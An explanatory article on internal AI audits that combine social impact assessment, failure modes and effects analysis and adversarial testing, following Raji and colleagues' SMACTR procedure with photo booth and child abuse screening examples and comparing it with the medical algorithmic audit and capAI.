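# Internal AI audits that combine social impact assessment, failure mode analysis and adversarial testing

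## What an internal AI audit is and why it combines three methods

In an internal AI audit, employees outside the product team systematically check whether an AI system and its development meet declared standards. The company runs the audit before launch, while it can still change or abandon the system. Some proposals build the audit from three older methods. A social impact assessment identifies whose lives the system could change, and how badly. A failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) lists the specific ways the system can go wrong. In adversarial testing, testers then deliberately try to make it go wrong. An audit that uses all three methods is a combined audit.

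Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, proposed the best-known combined audit. The nine authors worked at Google and at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that counts Google among its partners. They named their procedure SMACTR after its stages: Scoping, Mapping, Artifact Collection, Testing and Reflection. An artifact is a document that a stage requires or produces. They illustrated the procedure with two made-up client projects. One client wants a tool to screen for child abuse. The other runs photo booths and wants the camera to take a picture when it detects a smile. The booth is a useful example because its harms are easy to overlook when the worst outcome seems to be an annoyed customer.

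### Internal and external audits

Raji and colleagues take their definition of an audit from a software standard of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. It describes an audit as "an independent evaluation of conformance of software products and processes" to the rules that apply to them, from regulations to the maker's own plans and procedures. An audit therefore needs a standard to measure against and an independent evaluator. Both requirements cause problems when a company audits itself.

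Researchers who study algorithms often use the word "audit" more loosely. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a paper on audits of social media platforms, adopts a definition based on an algorithm's negative impact on "the rights and interests of stakeholders", and traces such audits to social science audits of the 1960s. Under that definition, an audit can rest on evidence of harm without a written standard. The combined audit follows the IEEE form by using a declared standard, and it examines harm through the social impact assessment.

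Most audits in the looser sense are external, meaning that people outside the company carry them out. A famous 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who also co-authored SMACTR, found large gaps in commercial face analysis systems' error rates between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. External auditors usually work through the product's public interface. They can send inputs and record outputs, but companies tend to guard training data and intermediate versions of a model as trade secrets. External auditors also tend to arrive after the system has already affected the people who use it. Internal auditors can read the design documents, inspect the data and interview the engineers before any customer uses the product, but they lack distance from the company. Outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible or independent, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), and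 Raji and colleagues concede that an internal auditor shares an interest with the organisation under audit. They present internal audits as a complement to external ones, partly because outsiders can check the documents an internal audit produces.

Auditors can sometimes have both access and independence, though. *Access Denied* (2025) describes outside researchers who worked with a hospital to audit a model that assigned patients to health programmes. They were able to measure the model's racial discrimination and help correct it. Another team audited a Danish government model of long-term unemployment risk with the government's cooperation. Such cooperation matters more than having the code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) reports an outside audit of the social media platform that used part of its codebase. Its results include a list of points the auditors could not resolve because they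 would have needed the engineers or because the company had not disclosed certain settings.

### Where the three methods come from

Social impact assessment grew out of the review of large development projects. *Reflections on Social Impact Assessment in the 21st century* (2019) dates the practice to the 1970s, alongside environmental impact assessment. One early case was a gas pipeline that two companies wanted to build through the Mackenzie River Valley in northern Canada. In 1974, the federal government appointed a judge, Thomas Berger, to consider the project's social, environmental and economic impact on a region home to four peoples (University of Waterloo, *The Mackenzie Valley Pipeline Inquiry*).

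Practitioners of social impact assessment at first copied the environmental method, then found that social effects behave differently. A pipeline disturbs a community as soon as rumours of it spread, before any digging starts. Over the following decades, the assessment went from being a regulator's tool to a management tool for the companies and banks behind a project. *Reflections on Social Impact Assessment in the 21st century* acknowledges that the company that wants the project usually commissions the assessment, that consultants risk being co-opted, and that the assessment is too often done for show. It also notes that companies rarely set out to harm communities, and that harm frequently comes from neglect or ignorance. That is a fair argument for requiring someone to look for possible harms, and it applies to AI as well. In SMACTR, the assessment covers how a system might change people's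 ways of life, communities, health and rights, among other things, and how severe the harms could be in the particular setting.

FMEA comes from reliability engineering. An analyst examines each part of a system and asks how it can fail, what would cause the failure and what would follow. In an example from the engineering text *Failure Modes, Effects, and Criticality Analysis*, a pump must deliver at least 800 litres a minute. Its failure mode, the specific way it goes wrong, is that it delivers too little. The cause may be a defective bearing, which may in turn result from bad maintenance. In the common version of FMEA, the analyst then scores each failure mode for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection, and uses the scores to rank the list.

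Sources disagree about who invented failure mode analysis and when. IEEE's *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)* credits the US military in the 1940s and cites a 1949 procedure, MIL-P-1629. The text with the pump example also credits military work, but in the late 1950s. SAE's *Recommended Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA) Practices for Non-Automobile Applications* (2001) says no formal method existed until the aerospace industry needed one in the early 1960s. The Reliability Analysis Center's *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993) credits NASA with the extended version, which adds a ranking by criticality. In *75 Years of FMEAs*, Barsalou (2024) says the literature is inconsistent on both the year and the inventor, and dates the method from 1949.

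The 1949 date has the best support because it comes from a numbered document, and NASA did not exist until 1958. The later dates probably reflect the method's spread. For example, NASA's *Procedure for Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1966) gave guidelines for the Apollo programme. However, the Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) lists only documents from 1974 and 1977 as the ones it replaces.

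NASA's FMEA procedure dealt with hardware, and the 1980 military standard expressly excluded software. SAE's 2001 guide did cover software, but a program that treats people unfairly fails in a very different way from one that crashes. In 2020, Raji and colleagues knew of no earlier use of FMEA to assess the ethical risks of a production-scale AI system.

Adversarial testing came to AI from computer security, where testers imitate an attacker to find a weakness before a real attacker does. Security specialists distinguish two forms, penetration testing and red teaming. In penetration testing, as *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) explains, experts actively try to find vulnerabilities in a computer system. In red teaming, they model a particular adversary and map the vulnerabilities from that adversary's point of view. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces the idea of a red team back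 through Cold War simulations at the RAND Corporation to Prussian war games in the early 19th century.

For language models, the term has broadened and now often means provoking a model into undesired or incorrect answers, whether or not an attack is involved, as *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) observes. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports that the term is used for cybersecurity tests, checks for discrimination and searches for harmful content, and notes a lack of clear guidelines for any of them. In a combined audit, the term has a narrower meaning. The tester, who need not be a hacker, picks inputs that should trigger failures already on the FMEA list. For the photo booth, one such input is a person with a straight face.

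### Why one method is not enough

A system can work reliably and still harm society. Raji and colleagues give the example of a power plant that produces electricity without interruption for years while polluting the river. Similarly, an AI system can pass every engineering test and still fall short of what its maker promised about fairness or privacy. Ordinary quality assurance would not catch this because it isn't set up to check for it.

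The photo booth's overall success rate can be accurate and still hide a high failure rate in one group. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people in a trial want a picture and the camera fires for 970 of them. A product team with a target of 95 percent would launch. But if 60 of the 1,000 did not smile in the way the detector expects, and 24 of the 30 failures were among them, the booth failed 40 percent of that group and about 0.6 percent of everyone else.

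A social impact assessment would have looked for the people the photo booth excludes. Raji and colleagues name autistic people, people whose culture treats smiling for a photograph differently, and customers who want another kind of picture as likely members of this group. But the assessment does not explain what causes the exclusion. The training photographs may have contained few such faces, the developers may have set the threshold for a smile too high, or the booth may lack a manual button. Each fault needs a different repair, so auditors use an FMEA to distinguish between them. The faults it lists are only suspected until auditors test the booth with people in front of the camera and count the failures.

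A company that skipped the analysis and only tested would find failures, because a determined tester can break almost any model, but it would not know which failures matter most. For example, fooling a camera with a printed smile wastes one print, while a camera that ignores an autistic customer at a family party shuts that person out. The two failures look alike in an error log, and the company can tell them apart only if it has already worked out who gets hurt.

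In a combined audit, the impact assessment shows how severe a harm would be, and the tests provide evidence of how likely it is. Auditors use the FMEA to link the two, choosing tests based on it and revising it when the results come in. This also answers a complaint the Department of Defense made in 1980, that FMEA's greatest weakness had been its limited use in improving designs. The department blamed analysts who worked too late and in isolation from the designers.

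Even when the methods are combined, an omission in one can carry over to the others. If the impact assessment omits a group, the FMEA will probably contain no failure mode for that group, and no tester will look for one. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that critics have faulted governance based solely on risk for missing the largest effects of new technology, including the 2008 financial crisis. They propose adding open "what if" questions and a wider range of reviewers. Both should help, but neither can guarantee that someone will think of the right question.

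### What the 2020 authors took from other industries

Audit findings are of little use if nobody can reconstruct how the auditors reached them or if the product team can ignore them. Raji and colleagues drew on industries with long experience of audits to design the procedures around the three methods.

They took FMEA, design checklists and traceability from aerospace, which by their figures has one commercial airline accident per two million flights. Traceability is the ability to follow a requirement from its source into the finished design. They caution that yes-or-no questions on checklists encourage box-ticking, so it is better to ask engineers to describe what they did.

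The internal audit's design history file, a running record of how a product was developed, comes from the medical device industry. US federal law requires device makers to maintain documented design controls, and a device's intended use determines how strict those controls must be. A tongue depressor is in the lowest risk class and a deep brain implant is in the highest. By the same reasoning, an image classifier needs less scrutiny when it is used to detect cats than when it is used to detect tumours.

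The idea that auditors should have full access comes from finance. When companies began to automate their accounts in the 1950s, auditors kept using manual procedures, auditing "around the computer". In the 1970s, a fraud scandal at the Equity Funding Corporation and a new anti-corruption law pushed companies to build controls into their accounting systems, and auditors then had to examine those systems directly. An outside auditor who can see only an AI model's outputs is in roughly the same position as the auditors of the 1950s. Internal financial auditors now typically have unrestricted access to people and records, and SMACTR is designed for AI auditors with the same access.

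Not all of this transfers easily to AI. Aircraft and device makers write down requirements first and document each step, while AI teams work in quick iterations and may have no written requirement to trace an output back to. Training data adds another difficulty, because changing one part of it can alter the model's behaviour anywhere. The older industries also have regulators, and Raji and colleagues say that internal audits there are only one part of a broader system of checks.

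### Company principles as the standard

Auditors need a standard to measure a system against. An aircraft part has a specification, but in 2020 there was no agreed equivalent for the ethics of AI, so Raji and colleagues proposed using the company's own published AI principles. They cite a count of at least 63 initiatives that had issued such principles. The made-up consultancy in their paper has five, covering transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy. The audit treats a breach of a principle as a failure, so a camera that ignores some customers fails on fairness, and a booth that stores face images carelessly fails on privacy.

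Critics object that such principles are too vague to test anything against and provide little or no accountability. Raji and colleagues answer that principles can guide an audit until something more formal exists, and that a risk analysis begins to turn them into practice. This answers the objection only in part. In the invented trial above, failure rates of 40 percent and 0.6 percent breach the fairness principle on any reading. But if the team retrained the detector and got the rates down to 3 percent and 1 percent, the principle would be too vague to determine whether they were fair. Raji and colleagues ask how close to parity a classifier must come, note that safety engineers usually define a level of tolerable risk, and suggest that ethics could develop something similar.

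Until it does, someone in the company has to choose the number, and they can choose one that is easy to meet. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that external auditors be able to define the metrics and criteria, and this applies at least as strongly to internal audits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed the safety policies of leading AI developers and found almost no role for internal audit in them. One developer, G42, did promise internal audits of compliance with its policy. A company can pass such an audit with a weak policy, and the reviewers noted that verifying compliance is different from assessing whether the controls work.

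Outside standards have since begun to appear. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues that internal audit can help developers meet their duty to assess systemic risks under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. That code does not cover a smile detector, so apart from privacy and discrimination law, the photo booth is still judged against the company's own promises and any numbers it is willing to attach to them.

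## How the combined audit runs from start to finish

SMACTR begins after a company has decided to audit a system. Raji and colleagues do not cover how to choose the system, though they call that choice equally important. They note that each industry has its own way of deciding and that a company can run the procedure in full or in a lighter form. The omission matters because a company that audits only systems that look dangerous would skip a product like the photo booth and not learn whom the booth excludes.

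The audit has five stages. Raji and colleagues divide the paperwork between the auditors and the people who build the product, as follows.

| Stage | Purpose | Product and engineering teams supply | Auditors produce | Both contribute to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Settle what the system is for and which standard applies | Product requirements; statement of AI principles | Ethical review; social impact assessment | – |
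| Mapping | Learn who built the system and how | Records of earlier versions | Stakeholder map (who worked on what); interview records | FMEA |
| Artifact collection | Gather the records of data and models | Model cards (one per model); datasheets (one per dataset) | Checklist of required documents | – |
| Testing | Try to provoke the listed failures | – | Test results; ethical risk analysis chart | – |
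| Reflection | Compare results with expectations and plan repairs | – | Summary report | Mitigation plan; design history file |

### The two client projects

In the paper, the photo booth company is called Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc., and the consultancy that builds and audits its smile detector is Company X. The consultancy's other project, the child abuse screening tool, resembles real tools that researchers had already studied at length.

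If the booth misses a smile, a customer goes without a picture. If the screening tool wrongly flags families, it can overwhelm staff and separate a family that could have recovered. If it overlooks a case, a child may be injured or die. Company X must also make many more decisions about how the screening tool should fit into the work around it, whereas the booth needs little more than a detector and a camera.

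Raji and colleagues published filled-in templates for the booth but left out experimental results, interview transcripts, the design history file and the summary report. The example therefore shows readers how to fill in the forms but gives no evidence that the procedure catches failures.

### Scoping

The product team starts the audit by giving the auditors the product requirements document, which sets out what the product should do, and a document stating the principles and standards that apply to it. The auditors use these to write down the intended uses. They also look for similar products, in the company or at competitors, whose problems might recur. They then write the social impact assessment and an ethical review of whether the use fits the company's principles.

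At this stage the auditors should hardly touch the system. Raji and colleagues don't explain why, but one good reason is that an auditor who has just watched the camera fire for 970 of 1,000 customers, as in the invented trial, may find it hard to ask whether a smile is a sensible trigger.

### Mapping

In the mapping stage, auditors study how the company made the system but still run no tests. They need help from the people who built it, so they first have to win support for the audit. They then draw up a stakeholder map, which records who worked on the product, what each person contributed and how to reach them. If a problem surfaces a year later, the company can find someone who remembers the decision behind it. The map also lets readers of the final report judge where its information came from.

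Auditors also chart the product's development and how its technical parts fit together, which is especially useful when a product contains more than one model. Suppose the booth used one model to find a face and a second to judge whether it is smiling. If the first model failed to find a customer's face, the second would never receive it, and the second model's error statistics would not include that customer. An auditor who knew only about the smile detector would miss this failure.

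The largest task in this stage is a set of interviews, which Raji and colleagues model on audits in finance and health care. Auditors talk to a range of people close to the development work, using prepared topics but following up on the answers. The argument for these interviews comes from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who points out that in a complex organisation, local decisions can each be correct in their own context and still combine to contribute to a failure.

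The booth could easily fail in this way. Suppose a data engineer chooses a public set of celebrity photographs because it already has smile labels. A developer raises the detector's threshold so that the camera stops firing at people who are talking. A designer removes the manual button to keep the booth simple. Each of them could defend the decision, but together they have left a customer with a neutral expression no way to get a picture. The three may never have discussed how their decisions combine, so an auditor who interviews them all could be the first to notice the problem.

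Interviews also bring out value judgements that metrics don't show. Lowering a detector's threshold, for example, reduces misses but increases false alarms. Raji and colleagues argue that choosing between the two requires stating what the organisation values. In the screening tool, the choice is between investigating more innocent families and overlooking more children in danger. An engineer may have made this choice by accepting a default setting, without seeing it as an ethical decision. Auditors therefore ask what the team's metrics leave out as well as what they measure.

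The auditors begin the FMEA during this stage, drawing on the interviews and on known problems with similar models and data. They rank the failures to decide what to test first.

### Collecting the documents

Before testing, auditors use a checklist to confirm that the development process has produced all the required documents. The audit review cannot begin until the checklist is complete. The checklist also lets auditors evaluate the development process, since a missing document may mean that the team skipped a step.

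The two most important records are model cards and datasheets. A model card describes a trained model, including how its developers built it, what they assumed, what it is for and how it performs for different groups of people. A datasheet describes a dataset, including how the collectors gathered the data, whether anyone reviewed the ethics of the collection and whether the data relate to people. The name comes from electronics, where manufacturers supply a sheet with each component's operating characteristics and recommended uses. Ideally, product staff write both records while developing the system. The booth's model card lists one possible misuse, treating a smile as proof that someone is happy.

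The booth's datasheet contains a mistake about skin tone. The booth's detector is trained on CelebA, a real collection of 202,599 face images labeled for 40 attributes, including smiling. According to Raji and colleagues, the faces are 58.1 percent female, 77.8 percent are aged 45 or under, and 85.8 percent are darker-skinned. *Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019), the source they cite, reports that 14.2 percent are darker-skinned and 85.8 percent lighter-skinned. The source is almost certainly right, since six of the eight face datasets in the same comparison are more than 80 percent lighter-skinned.

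In a real audit, this slip could worsen the imbalance in the data. One fix that Raji and colleagues suggest for the booth is to add pictures of people whom CelebA underrepresents, and a team using the reversed figures would add lighter-skinned faces. The auditor can tick off the datasheet on the checklist because it exists, so catching the error requires comparing the datasheet with the original source. Even the correct figures need some caution, since Merler and colleagues warn that the meaning of "darker" and "lighter" varies between the datasets. The figures also cover only skin, age and gender, but the booth's auditors most need to know how many people in the collection keep a straight face for photographs.

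The records an audit needs are often scattered across several teams or were never written. Raji and colleagues say an auditor can sometimes require the product team to write the missing ones, or can write them personally. They also suggest that auditors and engineers reconstruct missing records together, and that an audit can recommend better documentation for future work.

None of these remedies is as good as a record made during development. A developer who explains a decision months later may give a better reason than the one they had at the time, and an auditor who writes a datasheet then has to assess their own work. A careful auditor would put a date and an author on every reconstructed document and mark the points that nobody can now establish. The findings should also include the gap, because Company X's principles include transparency and accountability, and a team that cannot explain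 where its data came from has fallen short of both.

### Testing and reflection

In the fourth stage, auditors work with the system at length, starting with the failures the FMEA ranks highest. For the booth, Raji and colleagues suggest counterfactual examples, inputs that differ from an ordinary one in a chosen respect. A tester might compare two pictures of the same person, one with a broad grin and one with a closed-mouth smile. For the screening tool, auditors would try a range of user profiles and look at variables that correlate with race or poverty, to check whether the model has learned a biased association.

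Auditors enter the results in the FMEA and draw up the ethical risk analysis chart, which ranks each risk high, mid or low by its likelihood and severity. Raji and colleagues add the privacy risks to the chart at this point, because the photo booth handles images of faces and the screening tool handles data about minors. Auditors can identify such risks without testing, so they could record them during scoping, when the design is easier to change.

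In the reflection stage, auditors compare the results with the expectations they set during scoping and name the principles that a launch would put at risk. They then write a mitigation plan with the engineers. By now the design history file holds the documents from every stage, and the audit team condenses it into a summary report. Management then decides whether to launch. In the paper's examples, the booth can go ahead after changes, while the screening tool may have to stop.

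### How findings pass between the methods

The stages come in this order because the impact assessment informs the FMEA and the FMEA directs the tests. Auditors also use the interviews to judge severity, which they combine in the risk chart with the likelihood they estimate from the tests.

For the booth, the auditors might use the impact assessment to identify people who do not smile for photographs and rate their exclusion as more serious than a wasted print. In the interviews, the auditors learn that the booth has no manual button. They add a failure mode to the FMEA, "camera does not fire for a customer with a neutral expression", and rank it near the top. The testers then find people who do not smile for photographs. In the invented trial, the camera failed for 24 of 60 such people, so the auditors have a measured rate for a failure they had only suspected and can mark the risk high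 on the chart.

If the company skipped the impact assessment, the engineers would have to guess at severity or rank failures by frequency alone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that out of every 1,000 customers, the camera fires by mistake at 50 and ignores 24 who do not smile as expected. Ranking by frequency would put the mistaken firings, which waste prints, first. The auditors could still find the 24 failures without the interviews, but they might recommend months of retraining when adding a button would be enough.

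If the team reverses the order and writes the FMEA after testing, the FMEA tends to list the failures that the testers happened to find. It can look complete while leaving out failures that nobody thought to test for. An impact assessment that comes last has even less effect, because by then the company has paid for the system and has a reason to find the harms acceptable.

Auditors can easily skip updating the FMEA with the test results because the audit can finish without this step. The FMEA would then keep its original guesses about how likely each failure is, and the auditors of the next version would start from those guesses.

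There is a weakness in the link between testing and likelihood even when auditors follow the procedure. Raji and colleagues estimate likelihood from the failures that occur in adversarial tests, but they describe those tests as non-statistical, and testers choose the inputs because they expect trouble. A failure rate on such inputs is not the rate among customers. To convert one into the other, an auditor also needs to know how common the inputs are:

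share of all customers affected = share of customers in the group × failure rate within the group

In the invented trial, this gives 0.06 × 0.40 = 0.024, or 2.4 percent of all customers. The auditor should report both numbers, since someone who saw only the 40 percent would overestimate how often the booth fails.

### The medical algorithmic audit

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) adapts SMACTR for health care. It keeps the five stages but lists separate tasks for two kinds of auditor, developers and the hospitals that use the system, and recommends that they work together. A developer can retrain the model or change its threshold. A hospital usually can do neither, but it can restrict the patients or images on which staff use the system, require a human check, or withdraw it. The framework also provides for repeat audits, since a hospital needs to know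 how the system performs on its own patients over time.

Liu and colleagues replace company principles, the ethical review and the social impact assessment with two statements. They reason that medical AI projects already share the ethical purpose of improving health and distributing care fairly. The intended use statement covers the medical condition, the patients and the setting. The intended impact statement describes the intended improvement, such as a shorter wait for surgery. Their auditors also define outcomes so severe that they should never happen, as surgeons do with operations on the wrong limb.

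This gives a medical auditor a firmer standard than a principle such as "fairness", but it also means that nobody has to search as widely for people the system might affect. The medical audit tests for unequal performance between groups of patients, but only among people in the data. Those tests would miss a patient who avoids the clinic because of the system.

In the mapping stage, Liu and colleagues focus less on how the developer made decisions and more on the clinical work around the system. Auditors trace what happens before an image reaches the model, what follows from its output and which existing checks might catch a mistake. This helps them judge severity, because a missed fracture is less dangerous if a radiologist will look at the same image an hour later.

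They also ask for fewer documents. They consider access to the full training data a low priority, partly because a model's errors on its training data often bear little relation to its errors in use. They think a datasheet is usually enough, together with a diagram that follows the data from collection to the model and accounts for any that the developer discarded. They also think that auditors who can submit new cases to a model and receive its outputs get most of the benefit of seeing its code. That is plausible for measuring errors but less so for finding out why a team chose a dataset or a threshold, for which SMACTR's interviews are better suited.

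The most useful addition is exploratory error analysis. Alongside adversarial tests and comparisons of patient groups, auditors look for what the system's known mistakes have in common. In an audit of a hip fracture detector, this led them to a group of patients for whom the system did much worse than average. Error analysis partly makes up for omissions in the impact assessment, because auditors can find groups that nobody had listed, if their members are in the data.

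Liu and colleagues drop the ethical risk analysis chart and rank risks within the FMEA instead. They also suggest that hospitals consider agreeing in advance on a minimum level of performance, called a hard stop. If the system falls below that level, staff take it out of use at once, without having to debate the decision while patients are at risk.

### capAI

*capAI* (Floridi, Holweg and colleagues, 2022) sets out a procedure for assessing AI systems against the draft of the EU's AI Act. The draft required makers of high-risk systems to carry out a conformity assessment, a check before sale that the system meets the law's requirements. In most cases the maker could do this itself. The law settles part of what SMACTR leaves open, because a company must assess any product on the high-risk list, which in the draft included systems for recruitment and credit scoring.

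The final EU AI Act kept the conformity assessment. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) describes it as an overarching accountability tool for high-risk systems. A system that passes receives a CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity, and must also be entered in an EU-wide database, according to a lawyer in ICAEW's *How to prepare for the EU AI Act's conformity assessments*. A company that uses capAI today still has to check it against the final text, because capAI is based on the draft.

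The core of *capAI* is an internal protocol of 40 items covering a system from design to retirement. Each item has a named respondent. A senior manager answers for the company's values, a project manager for the data, a data scientist for test results and a product owner for complaints. SMACTR's auditors have to draw a stakeholder map to work out who was responsible for what, whereas *capAI* assigns responsibility from the start. It also covers much more of what happens after launch. The company must plan for changes in the data, give users a way to complain and consider what could go wrong when it switches the system off.

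The company keeps the protocol confidential, though it may have to disclose it in a legal dispute. For outsiders, Floridi and colleagues propose an optional public scorecard that describes the system's purpose, values, data and governance. They suggest adding an overall risk score, but the scorecard has no entry for error rates by group. A photo booth customer could learn from it whom to contact with a complaint, but not how often the camera fails to respond to people like them.

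capAI covers the three methods of the combined audit unevenly. It has no separate social impact assessment, but its protocol includes assessments of the data, of environmental impact and against the company's ethical values. The explanatory part describes FMEA as a way to analyse risks before development, including risks to fundamental rights, yet none of the protocol's nine design items requires it. The protocol first mentions FMEA in item 24, as evidence that the team has identified patterns of failure, and the examples given include an examination of incorrect predictions. Item 23 covers tests on extreme values and protected attributes such as race or gender. A company that followed only the protocol could therefore test first and write its failure list from the results.

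The capAI protocol also omits SMACTR's interviews. capAI states that an auditor must be independent of day-to-day management, but the people who manage and build the system answer the 40 items themselves. Unless someone else checks their answers, the protocol is closer to a self-assessment than to an audit.

In its favour, capAI draws on a review of 106 real cases in which AI systems caused public controversy. Half involved privacy and about 30 percent involved bias, which supports the protocol's emphasis on data. But the sample includes only failures that the public noticed, and a photo booth that fails to respond to some customers might never cause a controversy. The booth is also not an obvious candidate for the draft's high-risk list. For products outside that list, Floridi and colleagues recommend capAI only as voluntary good practice, so the company would again decide whether the booth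 is audited.

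## Defining the use and assessing its social impact

Raji and colleagues divide the social impact assessment, which auditors write during scoping, into two steps. Auditors identify the system's impacts, then judge how severe they would be where the system will be used. For both steps, they need to know what the system is for, what went wrong with similar systems and who will come into contact with this one. The assessment then goes to an ethical review, where reviewers consider whether the company should build the system at all.

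### Stating the use and listing the people

An intended use is more specific than a feature. The *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (Microsoft, 2022) defines it as a description of who will use the system, for what task, and where. "Detects smiles" is a feature of the photo booth. An intended use would be "guests at a party take souvenir pictures of themselves, with no staff present". From this description, the auditor can see that a guest whose smile the booth misses will have nobody to ask for help. The description also excludes some uses, such as passport photographs. Many countries require a neutral expression in these, so a booth triggered only by smiles cannot take them, and the company should say so before anyone installs one in a post office.

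The auditors then look for comparable systems. For the child abuse screening tool, the obvious comparison is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used it since August 2016 to score families when someone calls the child welfare hotline, according to *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026), which examines the official documents about it. For the booth, the nearest match is another company's smile detector. Face recognition products are also relevant because they raise similar questions about consent, even though the booth doesn't identify anyone.

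Users are easier to list than the other people a system affects. Hotline staff use the screening tool, but the families it scores do not. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) report in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that the Allegheny tool also drew on mental health, criminal justice and education records, sometimes from several generations of a family. A grandparent's old conviction could therefore affect a grandchild's score. The photo booth also affects people other than its customers, including passers-by in the background and the celebrities whose pictures the developers used for training.

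### Eight kinds of impact

Raji and colleagues take their impact categories from Frank Vanclay, a scholar of social impact assessment. The table applies these categories to the two clients. The entries on family separation, the death or injury of a child, the booth's excluded customers and its face data come from Raji and colleagues. The other entries are illustrations.

| What the system could change | Child abuse screening tool | Photo booth |
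|---|---|---|
| Way of life | Parents rearrange work around an investigation | Guests stop using the booth |
| Culture | Staff read unfamiliar customs as signs of danger | Customers put on a grin to get a picture |
| Community | Neighbours avoid public services that keep records on them | Some guests are missing from the party's pictures |
| Political systems | Residents cannot easily challenge the agency's decisions | Little effect |
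| Environment | Little effect | Wasted prints |
| Health and well-being | A child is injured or dies | Embarrassment |
| Personal and property rights | A family loses custody of a child | The booth keeps face images without consent |
| Experiences, good or bad | Relief at early help, or fear of the hotline | Fun, or the feeling that the machine ignores you |

Some of these effects would not appear in an error log. If a customer dislikes smiling for photographs but forces a grin, the booth records a success, so the 970 successes in the invented trial could include people who had to change their behaviour to suit the camera. An auditor would find these effects only by asking customers.

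Raji and colleagues define severity as the degree to which the context could amplify a harm, but give no scale. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire for federal departments, takes into account how long an effect lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. A missed picture at a wedding, for example, is a small but permanent loss. Asking whether the person has an alternative also helps. If the photo booth has a manual button, a guest whose smile it misses loses only a few seconds. Auditors can record these reasons in words during scoping and convert them into a severity score when they write the FMEA.

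### Weighing the two errors in child abuse screening

The auditors need to trace what usually follows each of the screening tool's two errors, as well as the worst that can follow. If they compare only the worst outcomes, a child's death after a false negative will outweigh a family's separation after a false positive, and they will conclude that the agency should investigate every family.

A false positive leads first to an investigation, and the child is separated from their family only if other people later decide on it. In Allegheny, the investigators did not see the score. A missed case does not always end in injury, since a teacher or neighbour may call again. Staff overwhelmed by false positives are also more likely to miss a child in danger.

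Elementary decision theory shows how much depends on the severity ratings. Let F be the harm of investigating a safe family, M the harm of missing a child in danger, and p the probability that a particular child is in danger. If an investigation would protect the child, it does more good than harm when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agency considers missing a child in danger 19 times as bad as investigating a family needlessly. It should then investigate whenever the probability of danger exceeds 5 percent, and about 19 in 20 of the families just above that threshold would be safe. If the ratio is 99 to 1, the threshold falls to 1 percent and about 99 in 100 of the families just above it would be safe. A parent who has been through a needless investigation might choose a very different ratio from an adult whom the agency failed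 to protect as a child, so the assessment should state who chose the ratio and why.

Under the formula, protecting a child in one family can also justify harming another family, regardless of which families are harmed. In a study that Pandey and Saxena cite, the Allegheny algorithm alone would have produced a 20 percent disparity between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children. Hotline workers, who could overrule the algorithm, reduced the disparity to 9 percent. An auditor who recorded only the total number of false positives would miss such a disparity.

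### Whom the photo booth excludes and what it keeps

The booth's most serious harm is probably that it excludes people who do not smile for photographs, such as some autistic customers. Its handling of face images could make this worse. Raji and colleagues do not specify what face data their imaginary booth stores, so the auditors would have to ask the developers, most importantly whether it saves the images in which it finds no smile.

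To detect a smile, the camera has to analyse faces before it takes a picture. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it analyses ten images a second. It would analyse 30 images of a guest who smiles after three seconds, and 600 of a guest with a neutral expression who gives up after a minute. If the company keeps all the images to improve the detector, it will have 20 times as much face data from the second guest, who never got a picture. Assessors who list fairness and privacy harms separately could easily miss that both fall on the same person.

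Raji and colleagues suggest leaving the smile trigger off until the customer gives permission on the screen, and adding a notice about storage and consent. Asking permission first would help with privacy, and also with exclusion if the booth has another way to take a picture. It would not protect the passer-by in the background, and a child could press "yes" without understanding the question. Deleting unused images immediately would protect both better.

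### The ethical review

For the ethical review, Raji and colleagues recommend an internal board modelled on those that protect volunteers in medical research. They consider independent experts and members of marginalised groups essential to the review, because developers often cannot see their own assumptions. They also suggest asking reviewers, after they give a first opinion, whether they might later have reason to regret the decision.

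Reviewers need to be free to question a system's purpose as well as its performance. Allegheny County commissioned an outside ethical review of its tool, and the two reviewers found "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure". Pandey and Saxena object that the reviewers never asked whether signs of poverty should count as signs of danger to a child. The reviewers have a point if the alternative is a less accurate judgement about the same families. But an accurate tool can still be unfair if it predicts the wrong thing, and a review that starts from accuracy is unlikely to reveal that.

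### What the templates ask

A company can take its assessment questions from published templates, which differ in who completes them and whether they produce a score.

| Template | Who completes it | What it covers | Score | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's template | Product team | Intended uses, benefits and harms for each affected party, failures, misuse | None; three yes-or-no triggers for sensitive uses | Reviewers sign off before development begins |
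| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Federal department | Reasons for automation, rights, health, economic interests, data, safeguards | Up to 169 risk points, giving four levels | Safeguards for that level; the department publishes the results |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and some companies that use high-risk systems | Groups likely to be affected, specific risks to them, human oversight, complaints | None | The organisation notifies a regulator |

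The international standard ISO/IEC 42005:2025 gives organisations broader guidance on carrying out and documenting impact assessments of AI systems.

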